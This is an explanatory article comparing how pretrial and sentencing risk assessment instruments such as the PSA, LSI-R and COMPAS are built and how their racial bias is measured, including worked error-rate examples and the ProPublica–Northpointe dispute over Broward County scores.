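# Racial bias in pretrial and sentencing risk assessment: the Public Safety Assessment, the LSI-R and other instruments compared with COMPAS

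## What courts use risk scores for and how their errors are counted

In American criminal justice, a risk assessment instrument is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person, such as age and past arrests, into a score for the likelihood of a future event, usually a new arrest or a missed court date. Judges, pretrial officers and probation officers see the score before they decide what to do with the person. Well-known instruments include the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor pretrial instrument funded by the philanthropy Arnold Ventures; the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), an interview-based instrument that agencies use mainly after conviction; and COMPAS, a commercial set of scales from Northpointe (now equivant). In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe answered that a given score meant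 roughly the same risk for Black and White defendants. The two sides used different measures of bias, and much of the argument since then has been about which measure matters.

### Release, sentence, supervision

Before trial, a judge or magistrate can release a defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as electronic monitoring, set money bail, or order detention outright. The first hearing takes place a day or two after arrest and in many places lasts between ten seconds and a few minutes (Dobbie and Yang, 2021, *The US Pretrial System*). The judge has to weigh the liberty of someone the law presumes innocent against the chance that they will miss a court date and, in the federal system and at least 40 states, the danger they pose to the public.

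The score normally only informs that choice. In Kentucky, a pretrial officer presents the facts of an arrest to a judge within 24 hours of booking, usually by phone. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) studied a Kentucky programme, phased in from 2013 to 2017, that automatically released people with low risk scores and certain misdemeanour charges, without a judge's decision.

A wrong detention seriously harms the defendant. Courts in Philadelphia and Miami assign defendants more or less at random to strict or lenient bail judges, which lets researchers compare similar people who were detained and released. Dobbie and Yang report that, among defendants whose detention depended on the judge they drew, detention raised the chance of conviction by 14 percentage points, largely through guilty pleas, and lowered the chance of formal employment three to four years later by 9.4 points.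 Detention also reduced the chance of missing a court appearance by 15.6 points and of rearrest before the case ended by 18.9 points. But it raised the chance of rearrest after the case ended by 12.1 points, offsetting nearly two-thirds of the earlier drop in rearrest.

A wrong release results in a new crime or a missed hearing. In the 75 largest counties in 2009, 17% of released felony defendants missed a court date and 16% were arrested again within a year. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, by Stevenson and Mayson, asked survey respondents to weigh such harms against time in jail. The median respondent rated a month in jail as bad as suffering an aggravated assault. In the highest-risk group of a COMPAS validation study, the chance of a violent rearrest within a month was 2.5%, so a court would have to jail 40 such people for a month to expect to prevent one violent offence.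 Survey answers about hypothetical harms can't support a precise ratio, but 40 to one is far from the one to one that the median answer implies. Zeng (2026), in *Jail Inmates in 2024*, counted 450,700 people without a conviction in local jails at midyear 2024, 68% of all inmates.

At sentencing, the person has already been convicted, and the score helps the judge choose a penalty within limits set by the offence. *Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) gives the example of a crime that deserves five to nine years in prison, for which a judge might choose eight if the offender is high risk. A person wrongly rated high risk can spend extra years in prison, while a person wrongly rated low risk can commit a crime that a longer sentence would have delayed. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS at sentencing for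 narrower purposes. According to the ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*, a judge may treat the score as one factor in diverting a prison-bound offender to an alternative, or in deciding whether supervision in the community is safe. The judge may not use it to decide how severe the sentence should be. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a judge who refuses diversion because of a high score still sends the person to prison.

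Probation and parole officers make the third kind of decision, which is how closely to supervise someone in the community and which programmes to assign. A federal officer takes 15 to 30 minutes to fill in the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) when a person's supervision begins. A high score can lead to drug treatment or help with finding work, but it also leads to closer control, and a person who refuses a service breaks the terms of release. Local jails held 105,900 people for probation violations at midyear 2024. If a score is too low, a person likely to offend again gets little help and little oversight.

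### Counting the errors

An instrument produces a number or a category, and each number corresponds to the rate of some outcome in past data. The PSA has separate scales for three outcomes: failure to appear in court (FTA), a new arrest (new criminal activity, NCA) and a new arrest for a violent offence (NVCA). According to APPR's *PSA Research*, a summary by a pretrial-reform initiative, 9% of people in New Jersey with the lowest NCA score faced a new charge while on release, compared with 53% of those with the highest. The top score therefore means that a person belongs to a group in which about half will face a new charge, but it can't be used to tell which half.

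A hypothetical county scores 1,000 people and releases them all before trial. Police later rearrest 300 of them. The instrument had put 400 people in its higher-risk category, and 200 of those 400 were rearrested.

| | Scored lower risk | Scored higher risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not rearrested | 500 | 200 | 700 |
| Rearrested | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group with the outcome, here a new arrest. It is 300 of 1,000, or 30%. The false positive rate covers only the 700 people with no new arrest. Of these, 200 had a higher-risk score, so the rate is 200/700, or about 29%. The false negative rate covers only the 300 people with a new arrest, of whom 100 had a lower-risk score, so it is 100/300, or about 33%. Positive predictive value covers only the 400 people with a higher-risk score, of whom 200 had a new arrest, so it is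 200/400, or 50%.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of the higher-risk group who were false alarms. Both measures count the same 200 people. Dividing by the 400 people in the higher-risk group gives 50%, while dividing by the 700 people who did not have the predicted outcome gives the false positive rate, 29%.

Accuracy, the share of people sorted correctly, is less useful than it sounds. The invented instrument gets 700 of 1,000 people right, but so would marking everyone as lower risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) similarly note in *Man and Machine* that where under 5% of people reoffend, a model that never predicts an offence is right more than 95% of the time.

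The county released all 1,000 people in the table, so the false positives here are people who were mislabeled but not detained. The number of mislabeled people who receive a wrong decision depends on the judge, and the law review article *Judging Risk* reports that decision-makers often fail to use the scores consistently. The table excludes people who stayed in jail, because nobody can observe what they would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

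Someone has to choose the cut-off between "lower" and "higher" risk. Suppose the invented instrument gives scores from 1 to 4, and the table above counts 3 and 4 as higher risk.

| Score | People | Rearrested | Share rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 2 | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 3 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| 4 | 200 | 120 | 60% |

With the same instrument, raising the cut-off to 4 lowers the false positive rate from 29% to 11% (80/700) and raises the false negative rate from 33% to 60% (180/300). Lowering the cut-off to 2 instead gives a false positive rate of 49% and a false negative rate of 13%.

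The right cut-off depends on how bad each kind of error is, so statistics cannot settle it. If false positives and false negatives count equally, a cut-off of 4 is best, because it produces 260 errors, compared with 300 at a cut-off of 3 and 380 at a cut-off of 2. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites estimates that a false negative is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as a false positive. Even at 2.6, the ranking reverses and a cut-off of 2 is best. The views of Stevenson and Mayson's respondents would support a higher cut-off again, at least where a high score means jail.

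AUC, short for "area under the curve", does not require a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. The invented county has 300 × 700 = 210,000 such pairs. The rearrested person scored higher in 136,000 of them, tied in 42,000 and scored lower in 32,000. Counting each tie as half gives 157,000/210,000, or about 0.75. A coin toss would give 0.5, and a perfect instrument would give 1.

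Researchers describe AUC values generously. Skeem and Lowenkamp set the thresholds for small, medium and large effects at 0.56, 0.64 and 0.71, and the PSA validation in Fulton County, Georgia, called 0.65 "good". An instrument with an AUC of 0.65 puts about a third of pairs in the wrong order, if half the ties count as wrong.

Calibration, which AUC does not measure, requires that the same score correspond to the same outcome rate in every group. If 40% of Black defendants with a score of 3 have a new arrest, 40% of White defendants with a score of 3 should too. If one point were added to the score of everyone in one group, the order of people within that group would not change, so neither would its AUC. But if the scores had been calibrated before, a 3 would no longer correspond to the same arrest rate in both groups. Equal AUCs by race in a validation study therefore do not rule out bias.

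### Three things people call bias

Predictive bias is a difference between groups in how scores relate to outcomes. Psychologists test for it by fitting a regression line that relates scores to rearrest and checking whether the same line fits Black and White people. A difference in slope or intercept counts as bias. Error rates are unequal when groups have different false positive or false negative rates, the measure ProPublica used. Disparate impact is a difference in how often a score or decision burdens each group, whether or not the score is calibrated.

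An instrument can pass the test for predictive bias and still fail on both of the other counts. Split the invented county into two groups of 500. In both groups, scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4 go with rearrest rates of 10%, 30%, 40% and 60%, so calibration is perfect. But group A has 100, 100, 150 and 150 people at the four scores, and group B has 300, 100, 50 and 50. With the cut-off at 3, the results are these:

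| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 38% (190/500) | 22% (110/500) |
| Scored higher risk | 60% (300/500) | 20% (100/500) |
| Positive predictive value | 50% (150/300) | 50% (50/100) |
| False positive rate | 48% (150/310) | 13% (50/390) |
| False negative rate | 21% (40/190) | 55% (60/110) |

A member of group A who stays out of trouble is almost four times as likely to be labeled higher-risk as a member of group B who also stays out of trouble. If the label leads to detention, group A also bears three times the burden of detention. Chouldechova proved more generally that when base rates differ between groups and positive predictive value is equal, the false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across groups.

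Skeem and Lowenkamp studied the federal PCRA in more than 33,000 Black and White offenders, matched on age, sex and offence. They found that a given score went with nearly the same chance of any new arrest in both groups, though for violent arrests the scores somewhat overstated the risk of White offenders. But Black offenders scored higher on average, by about a third of a standard deviation, and criminal history accounted for 66% of the difference. Penalties for high scores would therefore fall on Black offenders more often.

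None of the three tests is enough by itself. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) objects that false positive rates depend on who is in the denominator. If police arrested 200 more members of group A who all scored 1 and never reoffended, the group's false positive rate would fall from 48% to 29% (150/510), although nobody already in the table would be treated any better. Scores can also be close to calibrated while ignoring differences in risk within a group. If all 500 members of group A were given a score of 3, whatever their records, the scores would stay close to calibrated, since 38% of them have a new arrest, against 40% of group B members with that score. But all of them would be over the cut-off, including the 100 whose real chance of rearrest was 10%.

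Disparate impact can occur without a risk instrument. Among felony defendants in the largest counties in 2009, 40% of Black defendants were in jail because they had not paid bail, compared with 28% of White defendants. A court deciding whether to adopt a risk score has to compare it with the decisions its judges would make without it.

Researchers need data to determine whether the PSA, the LSI-R and other instruments err by race as COMPAS does, and the answer may depend on the measure they use. They also need data to determine whether an instrument simple enough to add up by hand predicts as well as a complex one.

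## How the PSA, the LSI-R, COMPAS and other instruments are built

A clerk with access to court records can complete the PSA without meeting the defendant. The LSI-R and the full COMPAS questionnaire require an interview of up to an hour, with questions about jobs, friends, drugs and attitudes. The instruments predict different outcomes, and a defence lawyer can check the arithmetic of some but not others. An instrument's design determines which facts about a person can raise the score, and therefore how racial differences can affect it.

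### The Public Safety Assessment

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed the PSA in 2013. Most earlier pretrial tools were based on data from a single county, and the PSA's researchers wanted one that worked nationwide. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, a background paper on the instrument, they collected nine datasets that others had already used to build or test a pretrial tool. Seven came from states (Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Maine, Ohio and Virginia), one from the federal courts and one from the District of Columbia.

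The datasets held 1,515,051 cases, and the researchers kept the 746,525 in which the defendant went free at some point before the case ended. The PSA has therefore had the selective labels problem from the start, because its points reflect the behaviour of people whom judges were willing to release or who could pay their bail.

The datasets contained 960 potential risk factors. The researchers narrowed these to nine with a meta-analysis, then by testing each factor alone and in combination. When one of the nine was present, the rates of missed court dates and new arrests rose by "5 percent or more", and the rate of new violent arrests nearly doubled. If the 5 percent is relative, that threshold is low, since a rate of 20% would only have to rise to 21%.

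Staff score the nine factors from the defendant's adult criminal history, as specified in *Public Safety Assessment Risk Factor and Outcome Definitions* (2018). In San Luis Obispo County, California, for example, probation staff check one records database for every case and a second for local cases. San Luis Obispo County Probation's slides, *Public Safety Assessment* (2021), state that the instrument does not consider unemployment or homelessness. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits users from changing the factors or points or combining the three scores into one, and requires that software calculate the scores.

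Anyone can check those sums, because the full formula is public. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) sets out the points:

| Factor | FTA | NCA | NVCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 |
| Current offence is violent and person is 20 or younger | – | – | 1 more |
| Another charge pending at arrest | 1 | 3 | 1 |
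| Any prior conviction | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | – | 1 | – |
| Prior violent convictions: one or two | – | 1 | 1 |
| Prior violent convictions: three or more | – | 2 | 2 |
| Missed court in past two years: once | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed court in past two years: twice or more | 4 | 2 | – |
| Missed court more than two years ago | 1 | – | – |
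| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |
| Highest possible total | 7 | 13 | 7 |

The table has more than nine rows because some factors have several possible answers and "any prior conviction" combines two of the others. A second table turns the totals into scores from 1 to 6. For violent arrests, the court sees only whether the person has a "violence flag".

| Scaled score | FTA points | NCA points | NVCA points |
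|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0–1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1–2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3–4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 4 (flag) |
| 5 | 5–6 | 7–8 | 5 (flag) |
| 6 | 7 | 9–13 | 6–7 (flag) |

A pending charge adds more NCA points than any other answer, though no court has decided whether the person is guilty of it. The violence flag depends heavily on the current charge. Someone whose current charge is not violent can reach four points only with a pending charge and at least three past violent convictions.

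Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old for shoplifting. The person has another charge pending, one misdemeanour conviction for a non-violent offence that brought no jail sentence, and one missed court date last year.

| Fact | FTA | NCA | NVCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Pending charge | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date last year | 2 | 1 | – |
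| Total points | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Result | Score 4 | Score 5 | No flag |

Small changes in the facts can change these scores. If the same person were 23, they would have five NCA points and an NCA score of 4. Without the pending charge, the NCA score would fall from 5 to 3, while the FTA score would stay at 4. If the new charge were assault, they would get two more NVCA points, which would trigger the flag.

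### From scores to a recommendation

The PSA produces scores but does not recommend a decision. The jurisdictions that first adopted it each wrote their own table, called the decision-making framework (DMF), which matched each combination of scores and charges to a recommended decision.

*Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2021) describes a simplified form of the DMF in Dane County, Wisconsin. It recommended cash bail automatically if the defendant had a violence flag, faced one of several serious violent charges or had been extradited. For everyone else, it recommended cash bail if either the FTA or the NCA score was 5 or more, and otherwise a signature bond, which requires no money up front. It would therefore have recommended cash bail for the 21-year-old, whose NCA score was 5, and a signature bond for the same defendant at 23, when both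 scores were 4.

Local officials chose that cut-off. A county that drew the line at 6 would have recommended release without cash for the same scores. New Jersey's March 2018 framework, reproduced by the advocacy site Mapping Pretrial Injustice, combined the charge with the FTA and NCA scores. A study of the PSA's accuracy by race can't show how a DMF affects Black and White defendants, because the DMF can add rules about charges and money that the PSA lacks.

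Arnold Ventures replaced the DMF in 2018 with a Release Conditions Matrix. A judge is supposed to use it only after deciding to release someone, to choose the level of supervision and support. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges jurisdictions with the older framework to switch, and to remove recommendations of detention or money bail and "bump-ups", the rules that automatically raise the level of supervision for serious charges. It also advises against colouring the high-score boxes red or orange, since most people with those scores will return to court and stay out of trouble. These are recommendations, so two jurisdictions that use the PSA can still treat the same scores differently.

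### The Level of Service Inventory–Revised

The LSI-R began as a form to help probation officers in Ottawa decide how closely to supervise each person. Don Andrews, a psychologist at Carleton University, reviewed studies of reoffending and consulted the officers. Together they cut an interview schedule of about 30 pages to a single sheet. In his 1982 report, Andrews tested a version with 58 yes-or-no items on 598 probationers. More than half of them were 20 or younger, and 83% were male.

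Andrews wanted the LSI to do more than predict reoffending. In *The Level of Supervisory Inventory (LSI)*, he explains that he preferred items that officers agreed were relevant, and ones that could point to something to work on with the person, over the smallest set of items that would predict best. Officers can't change a person's age or sex, for instance, even though being young and male predicts reoffending.

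He also left the items unweighted. When he weighted the sections of an earlier version statistically, the correlation with success or failure on probation rose only from 0.57 to 0.60, in 219 cases. He fitted and tested those weights on the same people, which tends to overstate how well they predict, so the real gain may have been even smaller.

The modern LSI-R keeps the structure of the 1982 form, minus four items on the conditions of probation. Vose, Cullen and Smith, in *The Empirical Status of the Level of Service Inventory*, list its 54 items in ten domains:

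| Domain | Items |
|---|---|
| Criminal history | 10 |
| Education and employment | 10 |
| Alcohol and drug problems | 9 |
| Companions | 5 |
| Emotional and personal | 5 |
| Family and marital | 4 |
| Attitudes and orientation | 4 |
| Accommodation | 3 |
| Financial | 2 |
| Leisure and recreation | 2 |

A trained practitioner interviews the person and scores each item on the LSI-R. Some items are yes-or-no questions, and a "yes" adds one point. For the others, the practitioner rates the person's situation from 3 (satisfactory) to 0 (very unsatisfactory), and a rating of 0 or 1 adds one point. The total runs from 0 to 54, and the standard bands are low (0–13), low/moderate (14–23), moderate (24–33), moderate/high (34–40) and high (41–54). The practitioner can override the result.

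Most LSI-R items concern "dynamic" risk factors, such as a job or a drug problem, which can change, unlike "static" factors such as a past conviction. An officer can therefore repeat the LSI-R after a year of treatment and see a lower score. Almost nothing in the PSA can improve except through the passing of time or the end of a pending case.

Suppose the court convicts the 21-year-old of shoplifting, and a probation officer fills in the LSI-R. On the items in Andrews's list, the old misdemeanour conviction adds one point. The missed court date has no item of its own. The officer then asks about the rest of the person's life:

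- **Work and school:** Is the person unemployed now, or often unemployed? Have they ever held a job for a full year? How far did they get in school?
- **Money and housing:** Do they have financial problems or rely on social assistance? Have they changed address three or more times in a year? Do they live in a high-crime neighbourhood?
- **Free time and friends:** Do they belong to any organised group? Could they make better use of their time? Do they have friends or acquaintances with a criminal record?
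- **Attitudes:** Do they speak in support of crime? Are they hostile to their sentence or to supervision?

If the person has a steady job, a stable home and law-abiding friends, the total may stay close to 1. If the person instead left school before grade 10, that adds two points. Being out of work, having often been out of work and never having kept a job for a year add three more. Two points each for money, housing, free time and friends bring the total to 14, which reaches the low/moderate band before the officer has considered drugs, family or attitudes. Only one of those 14 points comes from the criminal record, whereas on the PSA every point except the two for age came from charges, convictions and court attendance.

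Multi-Health Systems (MHS) publishes the LSI-R commercially. It sells the manual, interview guides and forms, and charges $4.25 to $10.25 for each software profile report. Users can compare a person with American norms drawn from 19,481 prisoners and 4,240 people on probation or parole, according to MHS's *Level of Service Inventory–Revised*. The scoring rule is public, since the total is a simple count and the bands are in print. It is much harder for an outsider to check whether an officer rated someone's attitude fairly.

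MHS now advises buyers to choose the LSI-R's successor, the Level of Service/Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI), released in 2004. Its first section condenses the LSI-R's 54 items into 43, and it adds ten sections to help officers plan and manage a case. The full instrument has 124 items, according to the US Bureau of Justice Assistance's profile, *Level of Service / Case Management Inventory (LS/CMI)*.

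### COMPAS

COMPAS is a set of scales that agencies can switch on or off individually. The full questionnaire has 137 items and takes about an hour, according to the Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*. Most of the scales describe needs, such as substance abuse or unstable housing, for officers who plan treatment. The two main risk scales estimate general and violent reoffending. Northpointe originally defined the outcome for the general scale as any new misdemeanour or felony offence within two years of the assessment.

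COMPAS calculates a raw score and converts it to a decile from 1 to 10. According to Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012), the company ranked the scores of a reference population, or "norm group", and divided the ranking into ten parts of roughly equal size. The composite norm group had 7,381 people from prisons, jails, probation and parole. A score of 4 means that about 30% of the norm group falls in lower deciles and 60% in higher ones. For the risk scales, 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

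A decile is a rank, so it does not measure how likely anyone is to reoffend. According to the guide, if a norm group happened to contain highly violent people, a low score on the violence scale would not necessarily mean a low risk of violence. The same raw score can also give different deciles depending on the norm group. By default, COMPAS compares men with men and women with women, but an agency can choose a narrower group, such as women on probation.

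The method for calculating the raw score is partly public. Northpointe lists criminal history, criminal associates, drug involvement and early signs of juvenile delinquency as the main factors in the general scale. For violent reoffending, the guide gives a formula with five inputs: current age, age at first arrest, history of violence, problems with work and education, and history of noncompliance, which covers failures under supervision. Each input has a weight, written as *w* with no value given. The weights for the two ages are negative, so being younger now or at first arrest raises the score.

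In one of the guide's examples of how the inputs combine, a 51-year-old man with five past arrests for violence or weapons, a first arrest at 33 and a clean record under supervision scores 3 on the violence scale. If he were 25 and had first been arrested at 16, he would score 8. The guide also states that a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and past failures under supervision can score medium or high without any arrest for violence.

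Critics have often described COMPAS as a formula with 137 inputs. Its developer, equivant, replied in its 2018 *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment uses only six, and that most of the 137 items measure needs. The counts differ partly because one "input" can be a scale built from many questions. The work and education scale alone has 11. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, counted up to 26 of the 137 variables as inputs to the violence score.

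Outsiders can't be sure that the printed formula is complete. When Rudin and colleagues found that scores in Florida did not fit it, Northpointe answered that the guide gave only an informal description for practitioners. The company also pointed out that every agency with a licence can see all the variables and the scoring process. The person being scored does not have that access. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court required presentence reports with a COMPAS score to include a warning that the company had kept the weights secret, but this doesn't help a defendant find an error in the calculation.

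COMPAS also has a separate pretrial scale, with its own data and formula. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS-II Factsheet* (2019) describes the version without age, the Pretrial Release Risk Scale II. Northpointe built it from 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, who took the full COMPAS assessment between 2005 and 2008 and then went free before trial. The researchers picked 38 candidate variables and used regression to reduce them to eight:

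- the number of pending charges
- the type of the most serious current charge
- past jail sentences of more than 30 days
- past failures to appear
- past arrests while on pretrial release
- a history of drug abuse
- time in the current community
- employment

The result is a score from 1 to 10 for a single combined outcome, a missed court date or a new felony arrest. A judge who sees an 8 can't tell whether the score mainly reflects the risk of a forgotten hearing, which a text message might prevent, or of a new felony arrest. The PSA reports those risks separately.

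The eight factors are public, but only licensed users and "stakeholders" can see the weights. Northpointe recommended that each new jurisdiction set its own deciles and cut-offs, since Kent County's might not fit. As of 2019, equivant knew of no published study of the scale's performance apart from its own development work, so nobody outside the company could say whether the scale's errors differed by race.

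### Virginia, the federal courts, Ohio and New York City

The Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI), the federal Pretrial Risk Assessment (PTRA) and the pretrial tool of the Ohio Risk Assessment System (ORAS-PAT) fall between the PSA and the LSI-R in design. They are short scales that include employment and drug use as well as criminal history. Like the COMPAS pretrial scale, they use one score to predict both missed court dates and new arrests.

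The PSA has some origins in common with them. Its developers used records from ten Virginia pretrial agencies, seven Ohio counties and the federal courts. They chose the federal data because the PTRA had been built from it, and the original version of the PTRA covered 93 of the 94 federal districts.

Like the PSA, these tools are now used outside the places where they were built. Mapping Pretrial Injustice found the revised Virginia instrument, the VPRAI-R, in at least 16 counties across seven other states. A local court guide in California, *Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (California Courts, 2020), pairs ORAS-PAT results with release conditions and lets a judge consider the score when deciding whether to detain someone legally eligible for detention. New York City has its own release assessment, which estimates only whether a person will return to court.

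| Instrument | Items | Static or changeable | Interview | Outcome predicted | What is open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA | 9 | Almost all static | No | FTA, NCA and NVCA separately | Factors, points and conversion tables |
| COMPAS pretrial scale (PRRS-II) | 8 | Both | For two items | FTA or new felony arrest, combined | Factors; weights only for licensees and stakeholders |
| COMPAS, full questionnaire | 137, of which the risk scales use a fraction | Both | Yes, about an hour | General and violent reoffending separately | Main inputs; not the weights |
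| LSI-R | 54 | Mostly changeable | Yes, 30 to 60 minutes | General reoffending | Scoring rule and bands; forms and manual for sale |
| LS/CMI | 43 in the first section, 124 in all | Both | Yes | General reoffending | Forms and manual for sale |
| VPRAI-R, PTRA, ORAS-PAT | Short scales | Both | Yes | FTA and new arrest, combined | Factors and points |

### How racial differences enter without a question about race

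None of these instruments adds points for race. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) states that the PSA also ignores ethnicity and geography. But many of the factors that add points are more common in some racial groups than in others, sometimes because of how police and courts have treated those groups.

The criminal record is the most important of these. A record depends on what a person did, but also on whether police were there to see it and whether a prosecutor pursued the case. If officers patrol one neighbourhood more heavily than another, two people who behave the same way can have different records. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* warns that heavy reliance on criminal history inflates the scores of racial and ethnic minorities. Criminal history was also the main source of the gap in average scores that Skeem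 and Lowenkamp found.

The PSA can also count a single past case several times. Someone who was once convicted of a violent felony and imprisoned for it gets one NCA point for the felony, one for the violence and two for the sentence. Those four points alone give a score of 3. If a court convicted or imprisoned that person more readily because of race, the effect would carry over into every later assessment.

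Pretrial detention can raise a defendant's later scores in the same way. Dobbie and Yang found that detention makes a conviction more likely. Unpaid bail kept Black defendants in jail more often than White ones. A first conviction adds a point to each of the PSA's three totals at the next arrest, and a jail sentence adds two more points to the NCA total. A defendant who could not afford bail the first time may therefore score higher at the next arrest than one who could.

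The choice between counting arrests and counting convictions also matters. The COMPAS pretrial scale counts a defendant's arrests and charges while on release, including those that did not lead to a conviction. In 2019 Northpointe was testing a replacement scale for California that counted such an arrest only if it had led to a conviction. The new scale also dropped the questions about employment and time in the community.

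Those social questions are a second way that racial disparities can enter the scores. The LSI-R gives points for unemployment, reliance on social assistance and, in Andrews's version, living in a high-crime neighbourhood. Black residents will get more of these points on average where they are poorer and housing is segregated. Questions about other people's records can have the same effect. The LSI-R includes questions about criminal friends, and COMPAS records whether the person's mother was ever arrested. If police make more arrests in a neighbourhood, more of its residents will have a friend or parent with a record, whatever they have done themselves.

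Finally, some items depend on the interviewer's judgement. Andrews called the attitude items among the more subjective on the form, and they were among the items trainee officers were most likely to disagree on. An officer who reads one person's silence as hostility and another's as nerves can give two similar people different scores. The PSA avoids this problem and the questions about poverty, but it relies almost entirely on the criminal record.

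An item that widens the gap in average scores between Black and White people can still predict rearrest equally well for both groups. Removing it could make the scores less accurate without closing the gap, because the remaining items may carry much of the same information. Andrews saw this with age and sex, which both added points in an early version of the LSI. He removed them partly because they made the form look ageist and sexist. When he rescored a sample of cases without them, every person stayed at the same level of supervision.

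## COMPAS in Broward County and the arithmetic of unequal error rates

In 2013 and 2014, most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answered the COMPAS questionnaire, and the county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared those scores with later arrests and reported that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of White defendants.

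### What ProPublica counted

The journalists used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in those two years. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, they kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and looked up each person's criminal record, up to 1 April 2016, on the county clerk's website. They matched the records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases.

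The outcome was a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years of the assessment, the period used in Northpointe's guide. Traffic tickets, some municipal violations and arrests for missing court did not count. ProPublica classed medium and high scores (5 to 10) as "higher risk" because, according to the guide, supervision agencies take more interest in them than in low scores.

After removing people with less than two years of data, the journalists had 7,214 defendants, of whom 3,696 were Black and 2,454 White.

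| | Black, low score | Black, medium or high | White, low score | White, medium or high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

Of the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, 805 had a higher-risk score, a false positive rate of 44.8%. For White defendants the rate was 23.5% (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was higher for White defendants. Among people with a new arrest, 47.7% of White defendants (461 of 966) had a low score, compared with 28.0% of Black defendants (532 of 1,901).

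*Machine Bias* opens with one error of each kind. An 18-year-old Black woman who had briefly taken a child's bicycle and scooter scored 8, and two years later she had no new charges. A 41-year-old White man who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery scored 3 after a shoplifting arrest. He later went to prison for eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse. Anyone who knows the outcomes can find such a pair in any large set of scores, so the error counts are much better evidence. The pair does illustrate how much age affects the score. In ProPublica's analysis, defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to get a medium or high score, with criminal record, sex, race and later arrests held constant.

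The separate scale for violent crime had a similar gap. Its false positive rate was 38.1% for Black defendants and 18.5% for White ones, and its false negative rate was 38.4% for Black defendants and 62.6% for White ones. It was also less useful, since only 20% of the people with a medium or high score had a new arrest for a violent crime.

ProPublica also tested whether differences in criminal history could explain why Black defendants scored higher. Its regression on 6,172 defendants controlled for age, sex, number of prior offences, whether the charge was a misdemeanour or a felony, and whether the person was arrested again within two years. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than White ones to get a medium or high score. This is weaker evidence than the simple counts, because the regression used only three age bands, so a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old counted as the same age.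 If the Black defendants in a band were younger on average than the White ones, part of the effect of age would show up as an effect of race.

### The replies

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique, which mainly argued that a higher-risk score was about equally predictive in both groups. By ProPublica's own counts, 63% of Black defendants with a higher-risk score had a new arrest (1,369 of 2,174), as did 59% of White defendants with such a score (505 of 854). ProPublica quoted the company as saying that the errors ProPublica had counted were of "no practical use to a practitioner". This objection has some merit. A judge at a hearing can see the defendant's score and wants to know how likely a higher-risk score is to be followed by a new arrest, which is the positive predictive value. The false positive rate is calculated only among defendants who had no new arrest, and nobody can identify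 them at the hearing.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three criminal justice researchers, independently reached the company's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, though they stated that they did not endorse COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They used psychologists' test for predictive bias on 5,278 Black and White defendants from ProPublica's data. The AUC was 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for White defendants. With age and sex held constant, Black defendants had 1.45 times the odds of a new arrest as White defendants. Adding the COMPAS score to the regression reduced that ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically distinguishable from 1. The slope relating scores to new arrests was practically the same for both groups.

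| COMPAS label | White defendants with a new arrest | Black defendants with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |

In each row, Black defendants had somewhat more new arrests than White defendants with the same label. If COMPAS had exaggerated Black defendants' risk, they would have had fewer than White defendants.

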